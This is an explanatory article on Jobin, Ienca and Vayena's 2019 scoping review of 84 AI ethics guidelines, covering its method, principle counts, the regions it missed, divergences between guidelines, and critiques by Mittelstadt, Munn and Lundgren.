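# Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines

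## How the 84 guidelines were collected and coded, up to April 2019

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, reviewed 84 documents in which companies, governments and other organisations set out ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid causing harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant and what they required.

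Jobin, Ienca and Vayena report that 88% of the 84 documents came out after 2016. That figure counts eight undated documents as recent; without them it is 87%. The oldest dated document, a set of principles for robotics from a British research funder, is from April 2011. Nine more appeared by the end of 2016, 24 in 2017, 36 in 2018 and six in the first four months of 2019. These dates come from the supplementary tables of the preprint, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the three put online before the journal had accepted the article.

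Google published its principles on 7 June 2018. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, they followed a letter from more than 4,000 employees who wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to assess drone footage. On 9 June the leaders of the G7 countries issued a common vision for AI. The German software company SAP published seven guidelines on 18 September. Saudi Gazette's *SAP issues ethics code for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that a group that included engineers, theologians, political scientists and bioethicists wrote them. SAP (2018) gave a general reason for them, the "significant impact" of AI on people, customers and society. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019,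 fifteen days before the review's search closed. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a policy manager in the group, supported the guidelines' aims in *Laying down the law on AI* but called them only a first step and noted that the framework was voluntary.

### Soft law and the suspicion behind the review

All of these documents are soft law, meaning rules and guidance that are meant to influence conduct but, unlike the hard law passed by a legislature or other competent authority, are not legally binding. Soft law can still carry weight, which is one reason it matters who writes it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cite legal scholarship on clinical and research guidelines in medicine, where non-binding documents have influenced decisions about as much as legislation has. They took the number and variety of issuers as a sign that many organisations wanted to shape AI ethics to suit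 their own priorities.

They also reported a sharper suspicion that companies were using ethics to avoid regulation. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler (2019) accepted that companies should contribute but wrote that they "cannot retain the power they have gained" to frame research on the effects of their own systems. He wanted public money for independent research, and he wanted companies to be required to share enough data for outsiders to hold them to account.

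Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, extended the charge to governments. He argued that ethics had become the new name for industry self-regulation, and that it appealed to anyone unable or unwilling to regulate properly. One of his examples is a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for this. His other main example is the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission didn't simply call for those rights to be implemented if it wanted them to govern AI, since nobody could claim them as rights once they were ethical guidance. He did not dismiss ethics, though, and proposed six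 minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent external oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark raised a related worry about who defines the problem. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, they analysed seven public statements on ethical AI, five of them from bodies that also issued documents among the 84. In their reading, the statements left ethics to technical and design experts and gave little sense that anyone might limit the technology itself.

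None of this establishes a motive. Wagner argued from a few cases, and Greene and colleagues from the wording of seven texts. Members of the EU expert group gave more direct testimony. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, or 26 including lobbying associations, and four experts in ethics. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told them that the group had first asked him and a colleague to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and that industry representatives then successfully pushed to have the term removed. Metzinger called the wider practice "ethics washing", meaning that companies join an ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. This account comes from members who were unhappy with the outcome, and the lobbyist whom another member named as chiefly responsible declined to comment. Metzinger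 also thought the final guidelines were the best document yet produced on the subject. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) later described an opposite error, in which critics of the companies trivialise ethics and moral philosophy as a whole.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena tested whether the issuers of the guidelines were arriving at the same principles, whatever their reasons for writing them. They did not try to determine those reasons, and their method could not have done so, because a document's contents give little evidence of why somebody wrote it.

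### The search

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena conducted a scoping review, which maps what has been written on a broad question without grading the quality of each source. They reviewed grey literature, meaning documents issued outside academic and commercial publishing, such as company principles and government reports. Scholarly databases do not index these documents, and there was no single database of AI guidelines. Some partial lists existed, and the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology points to an early one in a 2018 paper by Regina Surber.

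Jobin, Ienca and Vayena adapted their procedure from PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a reporting template with a flowchart for recording what researchers found, dropped and kept. They tested their protocol before collecting any documents.

| Route | Material searched | New documents | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four link collections | 68 entries | 27 | 27 |
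| Google results 1 to 30 for six phrases | 180 links | 10 | 37 |
| Articles among those results | 28 documents mentioned in them | 3 | 40 |
| Google results 31 to 200 | 1,020 links | 15 | 55 |
| Citations | texts and reference lists of documents already found | 17 | 72 |
| Monitoring until 23 April 2019 | newly released documents | 12 | 84 |

The link collections were web pages where people in the field listed such documents. Paula Boddington, who had written a book on codes of ethics for AI, maintained one, and the roboticist Alan Winfield kept another on his blog. The other two belonged to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose own AI principles are in the corpus. Of the 68 entries in the four collections, 30 met the inclusion rules, and three of those were duplicates.

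The researchers logged out of their accounts, cleared their cookies and searched Google in private mode, so that their own histories would affect the results less. They searched for "AI principles", "AI guidelines" and "ethical AI", then for the same phrases with "artificial intelligence" written out. Of the first 180 links, 142 failed the inclusion rules, 24 were repeats and four had already been found through the link collections, leaving ten. From the 31st result onwards, the researchers looked only for documents that contained principles and stopped following up articles that only mentioned them. They then followed the citations in everything they had found until they found no more documents.

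The preprint's tables record how the researchers found nearly every document, and different search methods turned up different kinds of issuer. None of the 27 documents from the link collections came from a company (the researchers classed OpenAI, whose charter is among them, as a non-profit). Google results supplied 13 of the 19 company documents in the corpus. Without the web search, the corpus would have consisted much more of documents from governments, researchers and campaigners, so the share of company documents depends partly on how Google ranked corporate pages at the time.

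### The inclusion rules

To be included, a document had to be written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the authors could read, and issued by a public or private institution. Its title or description had to refer to AI or a closely related notion. It also had to express a normative ethical stance, which the authors defined as a moral preference for a defined course of action.

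Jobin and colleagues defined AI fairly broadly. They included texts on robotics that treated AI as part of robotics, and texts about algorithms, machine learning or automated systems, such as a German ethics commission's report on automated driving. They excluded legislation, official standards, books, journalism, academic articles, blog articles and anything by an individual author, though these exclusions were harder to apply in practice. The list of 84 includes the principles of Unity, a maker of video-game software, under the title of a post on the company's blog, and the published article's reference for the framework of AI4People, a European initiative, is a paper in an academic journal. Presumably Jobin and colleagues gave more weight to the institution behind a text than to where it was published.

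Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted each document separately, even when several came from the same issuer. Microsoft, IBM and Intel each appear twice. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, appears with its reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018, and the engineers' association IEEE appears with two successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The 84 documents therefore represent fewer than 84 independent sources. The authors also used only part of some longer reports. They took the section of the House of Lords report on AI that proposed an AI code, and two parts of the French strategy led by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, so their counts would miss any principle discussed only in the parts they left out.

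### The coding

One researcher read the whole corpus in NVivo, a program for analysing texts, and tagged every relevant passage with a code, a label that records what the passage is about. The coding was inductive, meaning that the researcher created the labels while reading instead of taking them from a list drawn up in advance. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The remaining 2,277 covered other matters, including data quality, risks, the people a document addressed, and means of implementation such as audits, certificates and taxes.

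Two researchers then grouped the codes into categories, and the categories into broader themes, using the literature of normative ethics to decide which codes belonged together. "Explainability" and "disclosure", for example, both went under transparency. This produced thirteen ethical categories. The researchers merged two of them into others with similar meanings, which left the eleven principles that the review reports. A further round of coding, limited to the material already sorted under those principles, gave the number of documents in which each one occurred.

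As a last check, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared their categories with the ethics literature and used reflective equilibrium. This method involves moving back and forth between general principles and particular judgements, here those in the documents, and adjusting each until they fit together.

Neither version of the paper reports a measure of agreement between coders, such as Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people independently give the same passage the same label with how often they would do so by chance. The descriptions of the coding are also not quite consistent. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena write in their list of limitations that two reviewers independently carried out the inductive coding, but in their account of the method they describe a single researcher doing the first round. If the second description is right, the second researcher helped to decide where a label belonged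 but had less opportunity to notice passages that had never received one. A few missed passages would hardly matter for a principle found in nearly every document, but they could matter for one found in about half, because the review's main finding depends on which principles appear in more than half of the documents.

### Admitted limits and publication

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena acknowledge that a search for grey literature is harder to repeat, and more open to bias, than a search of a scholarly database, and they used the tested protocol to address this. They also acknowledge that Google personalises its results, and they relied on broad search terms and a large number of results to offset this. Web pages also change after a reviewer has read them. SAP has since rewritten its principles on the basis of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, so a reader who looks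 them up in 2026 finds a different text from the one coded for the review.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena say that their corpus may be biased towards English. The bias was probably stronger than the list of five languages suggests, because all six search phrases were in English. They found a French report on robotics research through citations and an Italian government paper through a link collection. They also acknowledge the usual weaknesses of qualitative analysis, citing the second researcher's work as a safeguard, and say that new guidelines had probably appeared since their search ended.

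Jobin, Ienca and Vayena submitted the article on 23 May 2019, a month after the search closed, and the preprint went online on 24 June. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the article on 23 July and published it on 2 September. The preprint and the published article cover the same 84 documents and give the same count for each principle. The published article has a fuller passage on soft and hard law, adds a reference to Benkler, and assigns one document, by the Information Accountability Foundation, to the United States instead of the United Kingdom.

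AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a list kept by a non-profit that studies automated decisions, includes 2019 principles from the OECD, the G20 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, none of which are among the 84. The Beijing principles came out after the analysis had ended, and RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI* judged them consistent with the review's eleven principles. The inventory also has entries dated 2018 that the search missed or the review excluded, such as a paper on AI in finance from Luxembourg's financial regulator and Microsoft's principles for facial recognition. In an interview for Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), sixteen days after the review was published, Jobin put the number of guidelines at more than 90.

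## What the counts showed: five common principles, and few countries writing them

None of the review's eleven principles appeared in all 84 documents, and even transparency, the most common, was missing from eleven of them.

| Principle | Documents | Share of 84 | Labels grouped under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 86.9% | 8, including explainability and disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81.0% | 16, including bias, diversity and redress |
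| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71.4% | 9, including safety, security and precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71.4% | 4, including accountability and liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56.0% | 2: privacy, and personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 48.8% | 6, including well-being and the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40.5% | 7, including consent and choice |
| Trust | 28 | 33.3% | 1 |
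| Sustainability | 14 | 16.7% | 4, including energy and the environment |
| Dignity | 13 | 15.5% | 1 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7.1% | 3, including social security |

The counts add up to 444, so an average document mentioned slightly more than five of the eleven principles.

### The line at half

Convergence here means that a principle appears in more than half of the 84 documents, or at least 43. Jobin and colleagues give no reason for choosing half. A two-thirds threshold would have excluded privacy, and a three-quarters threshold would have left only transparency and justice. Beneficence, the duty to do good, was two documents short of the threshold. It would have been a sixth common principle if the review had included three more guidelines that all mentioned it.

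The counts also don't show how many documents contained all five principles. At least 57 documents must have mentioned both transparency and justice, and at least nine must have mentioned all four of the most common principles. For all five, the counts allow any number from zero to 47. The true number is above zero, since the review cites a few documents, such as a policy paper by the Internet Society, under all five headings. But the review found convergence on each principle separately, which doesn't establish that most issuers had adopted the same five-part code.

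Some issuers appear more than once, including the AI Now Institute, IBM and the US National Science and Technology Council, which issued two reports with other bodies. Merging each issuer's documents would leave 77 issuers, and all five principles would still have majority support. Privacy, the least common of the five, would have the support of at least 40 issuers, just over half. Beneficence might also reach a majority, depending on how often the repeated documents mention it.

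### How grouping affects the ranking

A document counted towards justice and fairness if it touched on any of sixteen labels, while trust and dignity had one label each. A principle with more labels has more chances to be counted. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu observed this effect in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), when they searched 27 sets of AI principles for keywords on ten topics. They then added words of similar meaning using word2vec, which represents words as numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. With the longer lists, they found significantly more topics in the same documents.

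Still, the number of labels doesn't fully explain the ranking. Privacy, with two labels, appeared in 47 documents, while freedom and autonomy, with seven, appeared in 34. Trust appeared in twice as many documents as sustainability, which has four labels.

The counts also depended on which principle each label was placed under. Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, though it could as easily have gone under privacy. They put discrimination under justice and fairness, but also report that harm in the documents mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. A single sentence about discriminatory software could therefore have counted towards both justice and non-maleficence.

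In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon coded 40 English-language guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and found 49 principles, compared with the review's eleven. They separated explainability from transparency and accountability from responsibility. At least eleven of their principles appeared in more than half of the documents, including human control of the technology (70%), which has no counterpart among the review's eleven. The samples differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the number of "common" principles depends in part on how finely researchers divide them.

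Grouping may also explain some of the gap between non-maleficence, which appeared in 60 documents, and beneficence, which appeared in 41. Jobin and colleagues concluded that issuers were more concerned with preventing harm than with promoting good. They noted that the guidelines mostly discussed how to preserve privacy, dignity and autonomy in spite of AI, and largely neglected whether AI could promote them. In the preprint they suggested this might reflect negativity bias, the general tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. In the published article they added that issuers may have wanted to keep developers in check as a precaution.

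Jobin, Ienca and Vayena tested neither explanation. Another possible explanation is that their non-maleficence group includes safety and security, which a document about any technology is likely to mention. Rudschies and colleagues counted safety and security separately, and non-maleficence and beneficence tied at 67.5% in their sample.

### Frequency and ethical importance

Each document that mentioned a principle added one to that principle's count, whether the mention was a formal commitment or a passing remark. Under trust, for instance, Jobin and colleagues discuss a French report on robotics research that warned against trusting AI too much. That report is presumably one of the 28 documents counted under trust.

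A deeper objection is that frequency does not measure ethical importance. Rudschies and colleagues argue that a ranking by frequency adds up the preferences of whoever wrote the documents, so it favours the dominant view and can exclude an important but controversial principle. Their best example is freedom, which appeared in ten of their 14 documents from public bodies, nine of 14 from experts and none of 12 from companies. Its overall share was 47.5%, just short of a majority, but would have been 68% without the company documents.

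The count of zero probably understates how many companies addressed freedom, because five of them mentioned human rights in general, which include freedom. Even so, the example shows that the mix of issuers can affect which principles appear in more than half of the documents. Solidarity, the rarest of the eleven principles, fits the same pattern. The six documents that the review cites for it came from a trade union federation, the governments of Finland and South Korea, two European advisory groups and the network Women Leading in AI, and none came from a company.

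Jobin, Ienca and Vayena don't seem to have made the mistake this objection describes. Rudschies and colleagues credit the three with calling the five principles the "core ethical principles", but that phrase isn't in their review. They write of an "emerging convergence" and treat low counts as a shortcoming of the guidelines. They call the neglect of sustainability particularly problematic because AI needs so much computing power, and therefore energy, and they want the debate to pay more attention to solidarity and dignity. Ienca was blunter in an interview for Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). He called the study an attempt at synthesis, "not a conclusion", and complained that many people were eager to jump to conclusions about what the principles should be.

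The objection therefore applies mainly to readers who turn the five principles into a checklist. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena made that reading easy by putting "global convergence" and the five names in their abstract. Zeng and colleagues had been more careful, warning that if a set of principles leaves out a topic, its issuer may simply have chosen a different emphasis.

### Who issued the documents

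Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight, and non-profits and professional or scientific societies seven each. Alliances of companies issued four. A research alliance, a science funder, a union federation and a political party issued one each. Four more came from groups that fit more than one of these categories, and the last four could not be classified.

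By these figures, public bodies issued 26 of the documents and the private sector issued 23. The authors took the similar numbers as a sign that AI ethics concerned both sectors, though a search that relied less on Google would probably have found fewer company documents. Issuers wrote 24 of the documents for their own staff or members and 27 for several groups at once. Thirteen documents name no audience.

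| Where the issuer is based | Documents |
|---|---|
| United States | 21 |
| European Union, without the United Kingdom | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 13 |
| Japan | 4 |
| Australia, Canada, Iceland, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 1 each |
| International organisations and groups | 16 |
| No country given | 3 |

These are the published figures. The preprint lists 20 documents for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom, because the authors later reassigned one document. The 21 American documents come from only 15 issuers, since most of the issuers with more than one document are American.

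Thirteen of the EU's 19 documents come from organisations in member states: three each from Finland, France and Germany, two from the Netherlands, and one each from Italy and Spain. The review attributes the other six to EU institutions, but one of those is a charter by a commission of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a wider membership. The review also counts the United Kingdom separately, although it was still an EU member in 2019. Adding the British documents would bring the EU's total to 32, well ahead of the United States. Science|Business reported the EU's total as 19 and named the House of Lords and the Royal Society among the issuers, but that total excludes documents from both.

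### The missing regions

No document came from Africa or South America, except through international bodies to which their countries belong. Central America and Central Asia were missing too. Jobin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the debate "may not be happening globally in equal measures". In the published article, which used the same data, they wrote more strongly that this absence "reveals a power imbalance in the international discourse".

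Jobin told Science|Business that the people who later draft regulations and treaties might overlook regions that have published no principles. "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided," she said. Her prediction is reasonable, but a count of published documents is weak evidence of who had influence. Science|Business also reported that most AI development was taking place in richer countries, so the skew towards them was hardly surprising, and that Kenya had begun work of its own.

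It is unclear how much of the skew came from the English search phrases and the short list of accepted languages. Only two of the 84 documents are listed under non-English titles, one French and one Italian. Organisations working in other languages could be included if they published in English, as the Spanish company Telefónica and the South Korean government did, but this favours those already addressing an international audience.

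The language rule shut out any guideline that existed only in Spanish or Portuguese, so it could have hidden documents from most of Latin America. It explains less about Africa, where many governments work in English or French. A French-language document from Senegal would have qualified, although English search phrases might not have found it. The absence of African documents is therefore stronger evidence that guidelines were lacking than the absence of South American ones.

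China is the best test, because it was investing heavily in AI yet none of the 84 documents is Chinese. Timing partly explains the absence. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) came out on 25 May, 32 days after the search closed. Their lead drafter was Yi Zeng, who had compared the 27 sets of principles. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), an alliance of Chinese technology companies and universities released a draft self-discipline pledge on 31 May. By 17 June a government-appointed expert group had issued eight principles for responsible AI, and DigiChina's English *Translation* (2019) appeared the same day. A search that ran two months longer could have found all three.

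The Beijing principles touch on ten of the review's eleven principles, about twice as many as the average document in the corpus, and omit only solidarity. Including them would have raised most of the counts without changing which principles met the threshold.

But some Chinese guidance was available before the search closed. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standards Institute published a white paper on technical standards for AI. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* describes the institute as a think tank under the industry ministry. The white paper recommended three ethical considerations, which MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* gives as "human interest", "liability" and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Excerpts in English, including material on safety, ethics and privacy, appeared in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) ten months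 before the cut-off. The corpus includes an unofficial translation of a Japanese government report, so being a translation didn't rule a document out. More likely, a search for "AI principles" or "ethical AI" didn't find a paper about standardisation.

The 27 sets of principles listed by Zeng and colleagues also included a Chinese set, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, hosted on the website of their own institute in Beijing. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cite Zeng and colleagues' list, but their corpus does not include the Harmonious principles. They followed citations only from documents that had already qualified for the corpus, and academic papers like Zeng and colleagues' could not qualify.

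Yet the same list partly supports the charge of imbalance. Three researchers in Beijing, who could read Chinese, included one set of guidelines from China, four from Japan and none from Africa or South America. Nearly all the rest were Western or international. The researchers used English keywords, so their list may be skewed in a similar way. The review probably missed some Chinese guidance, but nothing here suggests that it missed enough to overturn the finding that richer countries wrote most of the guidelines.

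## Where the guidelines disagreed, and whether shared principles matter

Two documents counted under the same principle could still contain quite different recommendations. Jobin and colleagues found differences for all eleven principles and sorted these differences into four kinds: what a principle means, why it matters, what or whom it applies to, and how to carry it out.

### Transparency and its four kinds of divergence

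Some of the 73 documents on transparency call for explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached a result. Others recommend that those who build or use AI disclose information, but differ on which information. Jobin and colleagues cite three documents for disclosing source code, four for the use of data and seven for a system's limitations. Other documents call for disclosing the evidence behind a use of AI, or the money invested in it. A company could follow one guideline by publishing its source code and still fall short of another by not telling users when the system fails.

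Even a phrase that sounds like transparency can mean something else. The review groups the label "showing" under transparency, and Sage, a British maker of accounting software, headed one of its five principles "Reward AI for 'showing its workings'". But in the 2017 press release *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business*, the text under that heading recommends diverse training data and rewards for AI that acts in line with human values. It doesn't mention explaining anything to users.

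Issuers also had different reasons for wanting transparency. According to Jobin and colleagues, issuers mainly presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some gave legal reasons or hoped to build trust, and a few linked it to participation and democracy. The review cites ten documents for harm reduction and twelve for trust, which doesn't quite match that order. Only 24 of the 73 documents are cited for any of these reasons. A document could be cited for more than one reason, and a report by the Institute of Business Ethics is cited for all of them.

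Issuers also applied transparency to different things: data, automated decisions, the purpose of a system, or contact between people and machines. In *Principles of Robotics* (2016), Boden, Bryson and colleagues reprinted the principles they had drafted for a British research council in 2010. These require a robot's "machine nature" to be transparent, so that anyone who owns or uses the robot can find out what it really is. A bar code linked to a public register might meet this requirement without explaining the robot's decisions.

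Jobin and colleagues report that data protection offices and non-profits were the main proponents of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Their references support the claim about audits, since none of the ten documents cited comes from a company and four come from data protection authorities or their international conference. They support the claim about technical solutions less well. Of the six documents cited, three come from companies or their trade associations, one comes from a German government commission, and one is the French strategy led by Villani, which is also cited for audits.

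Other principles varied in similar ways. Justice could mean the absence of bias, a right to challenge a decision, or a fair share of AI's benefits. Public bodies stressed the effect on jobs, and companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Some issuers treated privacy as a value to uphold and others as a right to protect, and they proposed remedies ranging from collecting less data to passing new laws. A few extended non-maleficence beyond the usual harms to include psychological harm or the loss of skills.

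### Opposite positions on responsibility, trust and weapons

Many of these differing recommendations are compatible, since a company could disclose its data and source code and also submit to an audit. But Jobin and colleagues found opposite positions on responsibility. They cite six documents for the view that only humans are ultimately responsible for what technology does, and Sage alone for the view that AI should be accountable in a human-like way.

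The robotics principles are among the six, and one states clearly that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". In their commentary, Boden and colleagues add that a robot is never legally responsible for anything. Because it is a tool, a human is to blame if it malfunctions and causes damage. They suggested a register like the British one for cars to help people find that human. They also allowed designers and users to share liability where a design problem and a user's modifications together caused the fault. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, raised a difficulty with this position. If only humans are responsible, every robot that takes over a person's task replaces a responsible agent with something that isn't one. She wanted the implications analysed.

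*Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* does contain the opposite view, that AI must answer for its actions and decisions "just like humans". But that sentence appears under the heading "AI must be held to account – and so must users", and the company also called on the technology industry to take responsibility for developing AI ethically. Sage doesn't explain how anyone would hold a program to account or what the penalty could be. It may have meant only that a system's complexity is no excuse. The texts do contradict each other, but one side of the contradiction is a loosely worded sentence.

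The contradiction on trust is weaker still. In *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* (2017), IBM gave trust as a reason for transparency, writing that it is "vital that people have confidence" in the recommendations and judgements of AI systems if those systems are to fulfil their potential. Jobin and colleagues paraphrase this as a claim that trust is indispensable, and write that a 2014 report on robotics by the French ethics commission CERNA contradicts it by warning against too much trust. But one can consistently want people to trust AI without wanting them to trust it too much.

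Issuers disagreed more sharply about how to earn trust. Several wanted to make AI transparent or explainable, while the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, suggested making sure that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people can understand it.

The guidelines contradict each other more plainly on weapons, though Jobin and colleagues do not point this out. They cite a Green working group, a trade union federation and an Icelandic research institute as opposing military uses of AI, but the British robotics principles allow robots designed to kill "in the interests of national security".

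### When one principle gets in the way of another

Issuers can agree on every principle and still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of reducing bias in datasets while letting individuals control their own data. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, describes facial analysis software that misclassifies people because light-skinned faces dominate its dataset. A new dataset balanced by gender and skin type is a partial remedy, but building one means collecting more images of the people the old one left out. If those people control their own data, as guidelines on privacy and autonomy recommend, many could refuse to share their images, and the dataset would stay unbalanced. Jobin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the two demands appeared difficult to reconcile, but in the published article they wrote only that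 the demands might conflict.

Their other example is the conflict between avoiding harm no matter what and accepting some harm when the benefits outweigh it. The robotics principles include a similar case, a care robot that could record a vulnerable person around the clock and send the data to a hospital. Boden and colleagues wanted designers to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. If a loss of privacy counts as harm, a strict rule against harm would forbid the robot, while weighing risks and benefits might permit it. The outcome also depends on whose well-being counts and who weighs the risks and benefits, as Jobin and colleagues point out, and a hospital and its patient might reach different answers.

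Jobin, Ienca and Vayena feared that conflicts between guidelines could undermine a global agenda for ethical AI. They asked issuers to seek agreement on implementation as well as on principles, and wanted clarification of how guidelines relate to existing law. They saw the next steps as putting principles into practice and harmonising soft law with hard law. Technical standards would help, but it was unclear whether they would influence individual practitioners. Research ethics boards could assess academic projects, but they would need much wider powers to cover companies and governments.

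Jobin and colleagues also warned against pursuing consensus at the cost of cultural and moral pluralism. To settle disagreements between regions, they proposed "deliberative mechanisms", with intergovernmental organisations as mediators. They don't explain who would take part, or which disagreements a global agenda should leave unresolved. The preprint listed who should enforce ethical oversight as an open question, but the published article omits it. The warning about pluralism has also been easy to overlook. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), for example, summarised the review's recommendations in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* as putting principles into practice and harmonising them with law.

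### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Two months after the review, the same journal published Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), a fuller argument about the gap between principles and practice. Mittelstadt cited the review for the number of guidelines and compared AI with medicine, whose ethics also relies on a few broad principles. He argued that these principles work for doctors because of conditions that AI development lacks.

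Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health, and they owe patients fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in another person's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Companies and their employees owe such duties mainly to shareholders, so a developer who puts the public first may suffer serious personal consequences.

Medicine has also had centuries to develop norms of good conduct, often after terrible failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, covered only professional conduct, and respect for patients' autonomy grew later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Tuskegee Syphilis Study helped prompt American research rules in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history.

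The part of Mittelstadt's argument most relevant to the review is about turning principles into practice. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what each requires. A developer has to translate such a concept into norms for a particular kind of system, and then into technical requirements. Each stage involves a new moral choice, so Mittelstadt concluded that each needs its own justification. Even if every issuer endorses fairness, their agreement doesn't justify any particular way of making a lending system fair.

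Enforcement is also weaker in computing than in medicine. A doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. The main professional associations in computing can expel a member, but most countries don't require a licence to write software, so an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and scrutinising companies' business models as well as the conduct of individuals.

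Mittelstadt's point about justification is hard to dispute, and it would hold even if his comparison with medicine failed. The comparison shows that medicine had these supports, but not that principles are ineffective without all of them. Medicine also acquired some of them only in response to its own failures. Mittelstadt accepted that AI development could adopt stronger rules, although he thought this unlikely in the near term. Jobin and colleagues, who wanted better implementation and closer links to law, could readily accept his conclusion that principles alone are not enough.

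### Munn, Lundgren and the charge of uselessness

Munn went further and called AI principles useless. He argued that they are meaningless, because a company can define "justice" or "beneficence" to suit a product it has already planned. He also called them isolated, since the technology industry and university computing courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless, since nobody is punished for breaking them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to veto projects.

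His best evidence is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill with software engineering students and professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, and found no discernible difference between these participants and a control group. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI. All the interviewees acknowledged that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account.

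These findings cast doubt on whether giving developers a code changes what they do. But the experiment tested a general code for computing professionals, five companies are a small sample, and guidelines can have an effect in other ways. In 2016, for example, the British robotics principles became part of a British Standard on the ethical design of robots.

Munn also called the guidelines dangerous, arguing that they draw money and expertise away from better work. This assumes a fixed pool of resources, but he gave no figures to support that. He recommended broader work on "AI justice" and narrower work on accuracy and auditing, although he had listed justice among the contested concepts.

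Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replied that many guidelines already included what Munn wanted, noting that the great majority of the documents in the review called for transparency. He accepted that guidelines have little enforcement power on their own and that broad principles give too little guidance. He saw the main difficulty as operationalisation, or writing requirements so that non-ethicists can tell whether a product meets them. He thought AI guidelines were still in their "methodological adolescence" and would improve.

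Lundgren also argued that a principle sometimes has to be broad, because reasonable measures of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. This happens when a trait is more common in one group than in another and no system can predict it perfectly. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in group A will fail to repay a loan, and 20 out of 100 in group B. In each group, a system correctly flags 80% of the people who will fail to repay and wrongly flags 20% of those who will repay. In group A it flags 50 people, of whom 40, or 80%, will fail to repay. In group B it flags 32 people, of whom only 16, or 50%, will fail to repay. The error rates are the same for both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. Making flags equally reliable would require different error rates.

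A guideline can name fairness as the value and require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose. This is a good answer to the objection that contested concepts make guidelines meaningless. But it leaves the choice to the developers, which worried both Mittelstadt and Munn.

Lundgren took most of his examples from one set of guidelines with more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to ensure that trade-offs between explainability and performance are "appropriately balanced" for the context, with a note that explainability matters more in policing, while accuracy may matter more in healthcare. That is more useful than a bare principle, but two honest assessors could still disagree about what is appropriate. For enforcement, he pointed to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet EU standards. Binding law backs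 the CE mark, so it supports combining guidelines with legislation better than it supports relying on voluntary certification. His examples show that issuers can write more usable guidelines, but he offers no evidence that companies that adopt them behave differently.

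## How the review was used and tested, 2020 to 2026

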